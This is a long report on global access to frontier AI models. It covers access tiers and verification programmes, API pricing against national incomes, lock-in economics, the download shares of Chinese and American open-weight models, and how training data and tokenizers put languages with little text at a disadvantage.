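The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid plan in a supported country can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. This makes little difference to most users abroad. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The restrictions matter far more to a security team testing an attack or a biologist whose questions resemble dangerous ones.

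Life scientists apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
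| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

The published conditions do not require applicants to be American. An independent researcher can apply for Defense access with a paid plan and a passport or national identity card. Higher levels require evidence that is easier to produce in a rich country with an established security industry. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two testers with recognised certificates, a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent work.

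Nationality can still matter indirectly. An October version of Anthropic's page lists an organisation's legal environment among the possible grounds for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert its access or compel it to share that access. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized level, but existing Glasswing members move to that level without a new approval for current models. Early places in Glasswing went mainly to organisations in the United States and allied countries, so their easier route to the Specialized level is a small example of path dependence.

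Organisations outside the United States have gained access to the best models, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the clearest example. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

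Others can get some of the results without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos scan their code, list its flaws and suggest repairs, but cannot tell it to do anything else. This may be enough for a bank in Lagos that wants to fix its website, but a Nigerian researcher who wants to study new kinds of attack needs direct access.

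### Paying for a model

A customer in a supported country also needs a payment method that the developer accepts. In its 2025 help pages, Anthropic tells customers to check that their billing address is in a supported location and matches the country where their card was issued. A student in Chad, a supported country, may therefore be unable to subscribe without an international bank card.

The price of a Claude subscription varies by region, according to another of Anthropic's help pages. For the API, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a single dollar price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Text that the system has recently processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that these prices took effect on 9 November, when Anthropic cut the main rates by 20%. OpenAI charges the same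 main rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, so switching between the two top-ranked models would save a customer little.

In a month of heavy use, a programmer might have Fable 5.2 read 20 million tokens of new material, reread 200 million tokens of stored code and write 5 million tokens. These would cost $160, $40 and $200 respectively, or $400 in total, excluding the extra charge for storing text. The table compares this bill, and an illustrative $20 subscription, with rough figures for national income per person.

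| | United States | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income per person | $7,000 | $800 | $200 |
| $20 subscription | 0.3% | 2.5% | 10% |
| $400 coding workload | 6% | 50% | 200% |

National income per person counts children and people without jobs, and programmers usually earn much more than this average. An Indian engineer on $2,000 a month would spend 20% of that salary on the workload, not 200%. The subscription row, however, may understate the cost of using the best model, because in October subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan had to buy extra credits to use Fable 5.1.

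Low wages also weaken the business case for a model. Suppose the $400 workload saves 20 hours of a programmer's time. An employer that pays $60 an hour saves $1,200 and comes out $800 ahead, while one that pays $10 an hour saves only $200, half of what the workload costs. Only the first has a reason to buy the model, even though both can get it at the same price. If companies in poor countries use the best models less for this reason, they also gain less experience with them, and developers get less revenue and data from serving their needs.

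A price cut makes the model worthwhile for more employers but, like cheaper training, leaves the ratio between rich and poor unchanged.

### Keeping capability at home or driving buyers away

Restrictions could strengthen the American lead by keeping the newest capabilities in the United States, or weaken it by leading foreign buyers to avoid depending on American companies.

The release of Mythos 5 supports the first prediction. Selected American organisations regained permission to use it 76 days before the EU confirmed ENISA's access. That gap is not much shorter than the three or four months by which the best open-weight models trail closed ones. A head start is valuable in cybersecurity because defenders who find a flaw first can repair it before an attacker uses it.

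For most other work, the order gave Americans no head start. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 on the same day and regained it on the same day, and Anthropic's American customers went without it for more than two weeks. The order also barred the company's foreign employees from its best models. A permanent order like this could slow Anthropic's research, and it would end foreign sales of those models, which help pay for compute. A broad restriction can therefore damage the lead it is meant to protect, while a narrow one, such as the limits on Mythos, does the leader less harm.

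The evidence for the second prediction is mostly statements. The European Commission said such measures must not discriminate against partners and stressed the importance of technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a French developer. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so it would benefit if buyers agreed.

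Some Canadians concluded that countries like theirs need guaranteed access to foreign models, and others that relying on American technology is risky. The first view leads a government to sign a firmer contract with an American company, and the second to pay for an alternative. The EU has so far pursued both guaranteed access and independence. Its officials spoke of sovereignty in June, negotiated with Washington, and by September had more American models to test than before. One cybersecurity agency's access shows little about other buyers, though, because its job is to study the models that might be used against Europe.

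Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe or as a deliberate move against any ally. The facts fit this view, since the order followed a security report and applied to every foreign nationality. But a hospital whose software stops working has the same problem whatever the motive. Buyers have to judge how likely another interruption is, and an accidental one may be harder to predict than a deliberate one.

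The cheapest precaution is to be ready to switch models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that depends on a frontier model and to prepare for controls on other models. Being able to switch protects them if one supplier fails, but not from US government controls if the replacement is also American, as GPT-5.5 would have been in June. For that they need a supplier outside American control or an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

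Contracts will be slow to show which effect is stronger. A ministry that signed a three-year agreement in 2025 will not choose again until 2028, whatever its officials said in June 2026. Software developers can respond much sooner, because they may need only an afternoon to try a different open-weight model.

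## How a model becomes the default choice

Trying another model is quick, but a team that has built software, training courses and adapted versions around one model loses some of that work when it switches. If the loss is large enough, a model that gets ahead early can stay ahead of a better one. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens with technologies in general.

### Increasing returns and the keyboard

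Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers like A better and half like B better. Each buyer values a technology by how much they like it plus a small bonus for every earlier user, and picks the one with the higher total. If a buyer likes A better by a margin *m* and each earlier user adds a bonus *r*, that buyer will choose B once B leads by more than *m*/*r* users. With a margin of 2 and a bonus of 0.01, the threshold is 200 users. Beyond that, even buyers who like A better choose B, so B's lead can only grow.

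A chance run of early buyers who like B can produce such a lead. Arthur proved that when the bonus is positive, one technology eventually takes every new buyer, and nobody can predict which one. When the bonus is zero, the two split the market evenly. They also share it when each extra user makes a technology less attractive, for instance by crowding a service that is short of computers.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) tells the best-known story of this kind. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David names three conditions for lock-in: the parts of the system work only together, costs fall as more people use the same system, and investments in it are hard to reverse. The rival Dvorak layout appeared in the 1930s but never caught on, even though, according to US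 Navy experiments David cites, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Dvorak keyboard was probably never much better than QWERTY. The Navy's experiments had poor controls, and Dvorak may have been involved in them. A US government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that the owner of a better technology can profit by helping people switch, with discounts, free training or compatible products. They accept that history affects which technology wins, but doubt that markets often stay with an inferior one when people know of something better and switching would be worthwhile.

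Suppose model A has merit 10 and model B has merit 8, and every 100 local users add 1 to a model's value. If both are on sale from the start, the first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. Then suppose instead that a rule keeps A out of the country for a while.

| Users of B when A arrives | Value of B | Value of A | Next buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | A |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | Either |
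| 300 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 1,000 | 18 | 10 | B |

If the rule lasts until 300 people use B, B keeps the market after the rule ends, even though A is the better model. A new version of A released immediately could still win if its merit were above 11. Once B has 1,000 users, the new version would need a merit above 18.

All 300 users would be better off if they moved together, because A would then be worth 13 to each of them, but nobody wants to go first. Each person who moves makes A more valuable and B less so, and after 50 moves the two are equally valuable. A's owner therefore has to compensate only the first 50 people, with a payment that starts at 1 and falls to zero. This illustrates Liebowitz and Margolis's point. If each user would also lose 3 in work by changing models, that loss exceeds the gain of 2, and staying with B is sensible. The rule has then done lasting harm, but staying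 with B is no longer a mistake for the market to correct.

### What ties users to a model

For AI models, the bonus comes from what earlier users leave behind, some of which is much easier to move to another model than the rest.

Skills and software mostly carry over from one model to another. A programmer who has learned to write instructions for Claude and check its answers can do much the same with Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many companies that host open-weight models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so moving a simple application may mean changing an address and a model name, then testing again. Tutorials about that format help users of every model that accepts it. If the whole bonus in the example carried over this way, A would be worth 13 on arrival and B 11, so A would win.

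Adapted versions are harder to carry over to another model. Developers often adapt a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works only with that model. If they switch, they can reuse their training examples but have to pay for the training again. They also benefit from other people's adaptations. Many users can run a model on an ordinary computer only after somebody has converted it to a compact format such as GGUF. Alibaba's own team had published just 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Outsiders published the rest, which made Qwen more useful at almost no cost to Alibaba.

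Search systems may be the hardest to move to a new model. They use an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that a computer can find similar documents. Lists from different models are not comparable, so a library that changes its embedding model has to process its whole collection again. This may help explain why 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models on the sharing website Hugging Face date from 2022, and none from 2026, though forgotten software that keeps downloading old models could explain it too.

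Contracts can tie a customer to a model regardless of its quality. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. A company that already keeps its data on Alibaba's cloud, or has committed to spending a certain amount there, has a reason to choose Qwen before comparing its answers with those of other models.

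Researchers need a baseline, an earlier result to compare a new method against, and the comparison is fairest when both use the same model. A closed model may change or disappear before anyone repeats the experiment. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report. A model can therefore be the default in research even if few businesses pay for it.

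### Qwen's lead in downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest count of open-weight models, covering about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for six leading organisations up to July 2025, and they filtered out abnormal spikes. Since then, their own program has recorded download totals for every public model each day. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered and exclude embedding models and image generators.

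By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models led with 177 million, compared with 97 million for Chinese models. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of China's total, with 942 million downloads, and Meta's Llama family accounts for 476 million of the American downloads. Without those two families, American models would be slightly ahead, with about 247 million downloads to China's 208 million.

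Qwen leads by even more among new derivatives. Developers who publish an adapted model on Hugging Face can label it with the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count these labeled models if they have more than five downloads, excluding format conversions. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Later figures confirm Qwen's lead but vary by source. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, cites Hugging Face's count for 2026 up to mid-August: about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Rai reports 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, but CCPIT describes this as the cumulative total across all platforms. Alibaba told reporters that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, while a Hugging Face report that month, quoted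 by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, or 4.7 times as many as Llama.

Rai describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which developers adopt Qwen and build derivatives, which attract more users. The GGUF conversions show that outsiders do add to Qwen's value. But Qwen gained a steady 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. If the feedback were strong, that rate should have risen as derivatives accumulated. Either the feedback was weak, or something else, such as better rivals, was offsetting it.

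### Why downloads are not users

In Lambert and Brand's data, any request for a model's files counts as a download. If a company's software fetches a small model each time it runs a test, 50 tests a day may count as 50 downloads. If a bank downloads a large model once and serves a million customers from its own copy, that counts as one download. The program vLLM, which many companies use to run models, automatically fetches an old Meta model, OPT-125M, for its own tests.

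Small models gain most from this. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about the same as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The count excludes downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing platform, so it may understate use in China.

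*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) uses more careful data, in which the Chinese lead nearly disappears. The figures, which came from Hugging Face, count each user at most once per model per day. They cover 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, and count a download only if the model was less than a year old, because software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses any more.

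| Count | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Language models from three regions, cumulative to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models created in the year to August 2025, without same-day repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The second row, from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, uses figures from the same research project as the third. But it gives China alone 2.7 billion downloads, more than the 2.2 billion in the project's whole deduplicated sample, so it evidently includes duplicates. The shares in the third row are low because individuals and international groups account for more than half of the total. One group, lmstudio-community, has 16.4%, mostly from repackaging other developers' models. If people download its converted copy of a Qwen model, those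 downloads may count toward the group's share instead of China's.

This problem affects the ratio between the two countries less than it affects their shares. China's lead over the United States is about 60% in the first two rows and 8% in the third. The third count ends in August 2025, just after China took the lead on Lambert and Brand's measure, so the gap without repeats is probably larger now, though nobody has published a later count of that quality.

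### American models that do well for their size

Download totals for all models don't show which models a particular developer can choose from. Someone with a single laptop cannot run a 600-billion-parameter model, however good it is. Lambert and Brand list the most-downloaded models in seven size classes as of 23 May 2026.

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Developer's country | Downloads |
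|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million |
| 1 to 5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | China | 207 million |
| 7 to 9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 152 million |
| 10 to 50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | United States | 68 million |
| 50 to 100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 22 million |
| 100 to 250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | United States | 38 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 25 million |

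American models come first in four of the seven size classes. Lifetime download totals favour older models such as the two Llamas, which Meta released in 2024, so Lambert and Brand also compare models at the same age. They divide a model's downloads a set number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. A score of 5 means the model had five times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked one.

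OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60 days, when Qwen's newest model of similar size scored 6.7. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1, although GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 20 after a month. OpenAI had published no comparable language model for years before gpt-oss, so it had few adapted versions or tutorials to build on, but it still took first place in two size classes within a year.

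### Different defaults for different uses

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, records the tokens each model processes, which reflects real use better than download counts do. Lambert and Brand obtained its list of the ten most-used open models for each month. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by those ten rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek, not Qwen, led with 31.1% of the tokens, and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Both companies' models are large, and most people use them through a host instead of downloading them.

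These figures cover only the top ten open models. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was left in the top ten, though people may still have been using Llama. If the ten models processed 30% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a 72.7% Chinese share of their tokens would be about 22% of the total.

A later ranking does include closed models. In mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a general measure, because its users and choice of models are limited and its figures lean towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. The figures also leave out large companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic.

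Closed models remain the usual choice on Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. The same article reports that open-weight models handled nearly a third of Vercel's AI requests in June 2026. Closed models probably have a larger share of spending than of requests, because companies increasingly send easy tasks to cheap models and keep expensive ones for difficult work. At $4.40 per million tokens written for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, a company that has GLM write 90% of its tokens and Fable the other 10% would still spend 56% of its output bill on Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn far more from AI than China's leading firms do, which suggests that spending favors closed models, though part of that revenue comes from consumers.

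This division of work fits what the models can do. 凤凰网 reports that on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. Tasks cost an average of $3.99 with GLM and $13.41 with Fable. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A software company can reasonably make an open-weight model its default for routine programming, but a laboratory that needs the strongest scientific model has less choice.

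The default chatbot depends heavily on the country. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Use of DeepSeek remained low in North America and Europe and was minimal in South Korea and Israel, where other services already met people's needs. These are not neutral counts, because Microsoft sells competing AI services and estimates AI use partly from data its own products collect.

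Anthropic does not serve China, Belarus or Cuba, so they resemble the stage of the worked example in which A is still shut out. DeepSeek's high share there would demonstrate lock-in only if users stayed with it after better American services became available, which has not yet happened. The June 2026 order did not test lock-in either, because it kept Fable 5 from its users for less than three weeks.

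Africa is a more informative case because many African countries can use American services. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use there is two to four times as high as in other regions. If its share elsewhere were 5%, its share in Africa would be 10 to 20%, a large minority but not the default. Microsoft attributes this to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which needs no credit card, and to promotion with partners such as Huawei, including through telecom services. A free service can gain users this way without having the better model, and each new user adds to local experience with it.

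### Three leaders in about two years

Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama led with 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had 69% by February 2026. Before any of them, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of all Hugging Face downloads, mainly for small models that classify text or images. Mistral and Llama each had an established base of adapted versions and experienced users when a newcomer overtook them. So far, this market has not followed Arthur's strongest result, in which an early leader eventually takes every new buyer.

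Rapid growth is one reason a newcomer could displace an established leader. The cumulative downloads that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion, so five sixths of them took place within that year. A newcomer therefore did not have to persuade many existing users to switch. If growth slowed to 20% a year, only one sixth of the total would be new after a year, and an established leader would be much harder to displace.

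Models also become outdated quickly. Activity around a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026), and organisations that stop improving their models soon fall behind. Use of Meta's models on OpenRouter collapsed after the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the example, a rival's merit can rise from 8 to 12 within a year, which outweighs the bonus from a few hundred users.

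Feedback may not be necessary to explain Qwen's large share. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best. If 1,000 developers compare a model that scores 81 with one that scores 80, and all pick the first, it has the whole market without any advantage from earlier users, and could lose it just as suddenly. Qwen also comes in many sizes, so it can be the best choice for a phone or laptop even when another company makes the best large model.

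Looking at what happens after a leading model stops improving can help separate the two explanations. If people chose only the best model, an outdated one should lose nearly all new projects. Meta published few new models in the year to March 2026, yet Llama kept about 10% of new derivatives, roughly a quarter of its peak share. This suggests that switching costs are modest, although some developers may have found that an older Llama suited their task.

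Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, written around the start of 2026, said that overtaking Qwen in total adoption that year "looks impossible overall". The figures up to August support this. But Mistral and Llama lost their leads during long periods when a rival offered clearly better models in the sizes most people use, and Qwen has not yet faced such a period.

### Whether one dependence has replaced another

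Some developers, including Americans, have switched from building on Llama, an American model, to building on Qwen, a Chinese one. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD inflates that share, because it converted many large models to run on its chips and made no original one of that size. But some American developers do base their main products on Chinese models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes Cogito v2.1, an adapted version of DeepSeek-V3 that the company Deep Cogito released in November 2025 as the leading American open-weight model.

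A clinic in Dakar that runs Qwen on its own machine is safe from a sudden shutdown like Fable 5's, because Alibaba cannot take the copy back. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and companies that had relied on closed models began building it into their products.

The clinic would still need Alibaba for the next version, and it could not build one from what Alibaba publishes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If Alibaba stopped publishing new weights, the clinic's model would keep working but gradually fall behind. Alibaba's choices about languages and political subjects would also stay in the model unless somebody trained them out.

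Whichever model people choose, the hardware behind it is still mostly American-designed. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face don't have public information about their training hardware. Nvidia's chips were used to train 41.6% of all leading models, or about four fifths of those with known hardware. Chinese models can therefore be the default among open models while American chips remain the default hardware.

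Hugging Face reports that Western companies often look for non-Chinese models for commercial products, and this demand has brought new competitors. In autumn 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and the American startups Thinking Machines and Reflection released open models that attracted attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, a small fraction of Qwen's total but enough to give buyers an alternative.

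A country that builds no frontier models is better off with two foreign suppliers than with one. A ministry that can run either Qwen or gpt-oss on its own computers can refuse bad terms from either Alibaba or OpenAI, provided it keeps its training examples and test questions in a form that works with both models. Having this choice helps less with work that only the best closed models can do, and the leading suppliers of those models are still American.

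## Language data, and how weak performance limits use

A ministry that can choose between two foreign models gains little if neither works well in the language its citizens speak. A model's ability in a language depends partly on how much text in that language its developer could collect. This could create a loop in which models perform poorly in languages with little text, few people use them in those languages, and those users produce little new data.

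### From the web to the training data

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Only 5.1% of the world's people are native English speakers. According to *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), Spanish, French, German, Russian and Mandarin Chinese have roughly a tenth as much web text as English.

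Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use software to identify each page's language, remove duplicates and discard pages that look poor. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated how much of the resulting training data is English. They had each of several open-weight models generate 100,000 passages with no prompt, assuming that the mix of languages in the output would roughly match the training data. Meta has published the actual proportions for Llama 2, and the method's ranking of languages matched them well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. All the models they compared, even those designed to be multilingual, were trained on a much larger share of English than the about 40% in Common Crawl.

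Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, while about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl are in English. If Meta had taken all its text from Common Crawl, a page in another language would have been less than a tenth as likely to be included as an English page. Developers also add books, code and other sources that are mostly in English, so filtering explains only part of the difference. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may differ.

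Labelling errors by the software can also fill a rare language's data with pages in other languages. Suppose ten pages in a million are in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, and the software wrongly labels one in a thousand of the other pages as Wolaytta. The collection then has ten real pages and about 1,000 wrong ones. A developer who looks through it may reasonably decide to leave the language out.

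### Text that developers cannot easily get

Some languages have more material than their presence online suggests. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) gathered data on 6,003 languages for *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. They judge that more than a thousand languages that AI does not yet serve well have enough material to build on. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other tools. The material is web text or a Bible translation for many languages, and grammars, recordings in linguists' archives or the work of local preservation projects for others.

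To use a paper archive for training, somebody has to scan it, convert the images to text, correct the errors and get permission from whoever owns the text. The conversion software learns from examples, so it probably makes more mistakes in languages with little digital text. A shortage of digital text can therefore make it harder to digitise paper archives in those languages.

Copyright affects which languages developers build models for. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have unusually many models, which Occhini and colleagues attribute partly to their texts being out of copyright. A living language whose books are mostly recent lacks this advantage. The licensing terms of Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, also kept the researchers from publishing its rating of how securely each language is passed on, so they released only a rough three-way grouping.

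Recordings of a language may also be stored outside the country where they were made. The archives in the study include AILLA, a collection of Latin America's indigenous languages at the University of Texas, and Pangloss, which France's national research centre runs. A developer in Guatemala may therefore have to ask an American university for recordings of Guatemalan speakers. But these archives are online and may have saved material that would otherwise be lost. The study does not estimate how much text such barriers keep out of training.

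In one of the study's statistical models, having a Bible translation was the strongest predictor of how many AI models a language has. This looks like path dependence, since missionaries chose many of the languages with translations long before computers existed. But a Bible translation is also a sign that a language has an established writing system, which would help developers even without the translation.

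### What extra tokens cost

Tokenizers are programs that cut text into tokens. Many start from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that are common in a sample of writing. An English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three, so "hello" is 5 bytes and the Hindi greeting "namaste", in its own script, is 18. A tokenizer built on a sample with plenty of English but little Hindi turns "hello" into a single token and leaves the Hindi greeting in several pieces.

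OpenAI published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. With its previous tokenizer, the Hindi version took 90 tokens, 3.3 times the English count of 27. With the new one, it took 31 tokens, or 1.3 times the English count of 24. Gujarati fell from 5.4 times the English count to 1.4 times. This is a small sample, and newer models may have different ratios, but the change shows that a developer can remove most of the gap with English without waiting for more users.

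The next table uses Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In English, each query has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The model is assumed to hold 200,000 tokens in its working memory, or about 150,000 English words, and to write 50 tokens a second.

| Tokens relative to English | Cost of 1,000 queries | Text that fits in memory, in English words | Time to write one answer |
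|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28 | 150,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1.3 | $36 | 115,000 | 13 seconds |
| 3 | $84 | 50,000 | 30 seconds |

When a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same text, a legal-aid office pays three times as much for the same advice, and a case file that would fit in the model's memory in English has to be split into parts. The extra $56 is more than a quarter of India's average monthly income per person. Running an open-weight model on the office's own computer avoids the bill, but the model still takes longer to respond and can hold less of the case file at once. Training is also affected, because a billion tokens of such a language contain only a third as much content as a billion tokens of English.

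### How well models perform

Takase and Honda tested several open-weight models on school mathematics problems translated from English. These are the percentages that three of the models solved.

| Model | English | French | Japanese | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87 | 64 | 76 | 58 | 57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96 | 82 | 78 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96 | 80 | 76 | 83 | 84 |

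All three did best in English. If a Swahili problem also took three times as many tokens, each correct answer from Qwen3 would cost 3.9 times as much as in English. But the gap with English shrank between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, models of the same size from the same company, from 30 points to 21 in Swahili and from 29 to 12 in Telugu.

The amount of text does not fully explain the scores either. Gemma did better in Swahili than in French or Japanese, which have far more text online. Faults in the translations or in the way the test reads answers may have lowered some scores.

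Mathematical skill learned in English can carry over to another language, but knowledge of Japanese customs mostly has to come from Japanese text. Takase and Honda compared existing models given further training on Japanese with models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start. Scores on translated mathematics and general knowledge questions rose with the total amount of training, while scores on questions about Japan rose with the amount of Japanese training alone. Sarashina2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, answered 52% of one set of Japanese questions correctly, while a version of Qwen2.5 ten times its size answered 27%. Qwen was still better at mathematics in Japanese, scoring 76% to Sarashina2.2's 60%.

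Further training does not always help. One company's Japanese version of Qwen2.5 improved on questions about Japan, but its score on Japanese mathematics fell from 76% to 33%. All the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the trend lines explain only about 60% of the variation in scores, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models.

These results suggest one reason the gap could persist. If developers mainly want higher scores on translated tests, they can get them with more training in English and have little reason to collect text in other languages. But the results also imply that catching up would cost relatively little. Scores on questions about Japan rose by about the same amount each time training on Japanese doubled. If one language has 100 units of training and another has 1, adding 1 unit doubles the second language's total but raises the first's by only 1%, which would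 add about a seventieth as many points. However, speakers of the second language may not have enough money to make even that investment profitable.

### Where developers put their effort

Occhini and colleagues also counted how many models and datasets on Hugging Face are labeled with each language. They recovered old versions of the site's language list, one for each December from 2020 to 2025.

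They ranked the languages by number of models and fitted a power law, in which the language at rank *k* has *C*/*k*^α models. *C* is a constant, and a larger α means a steeper drop. The best fit has two parts, with an α of 0.89 down to about rank 116 and 1.69 beyond it. On this curve, the language at rank 100 has just over half as many models as the one at rank 50, while the language at rank 400 has less than a third as many as the one at rank 200. The drop steepens at Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Almost all the languages ranked above it are official languages of a state or an international body. English has about ten times as many models as the curve predicts.

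The Gini coefficient is 0.910, the same as if 9% of languages had equal shares and the rest had none. Some models list dozens or hundreds of languages, which can make coverage look broader than it is, so the researchers repeated the count with only single-language models and datasets. The coefficient rose to 0.966, the same as if 3.4% of languages had equal shares and the rest had none.

A model's language label shows that somebody worked on the language, but not how well the model handles it. Counting models by label therefore gives a hundred weak English models more weight than one excellent Yoruba model. As a check, the researchers searched thousands of papers for tests in each language and found that the tests were similarly concentrated. A language ranked below about 196 is more likely than not to have no test.

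On the study's fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers as another has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Finnish and several Sami languages also have far more models than expected for their numbers of speakers, which the researchers credit to the European Union's support for minority languages.

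Poor language coverage also affects Western countries. The share of languages covered by at least one model is 14.7% in Nigeria, 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. But unlike many Nigerians, speakers of indigenous Australian languages can usually use English instead.

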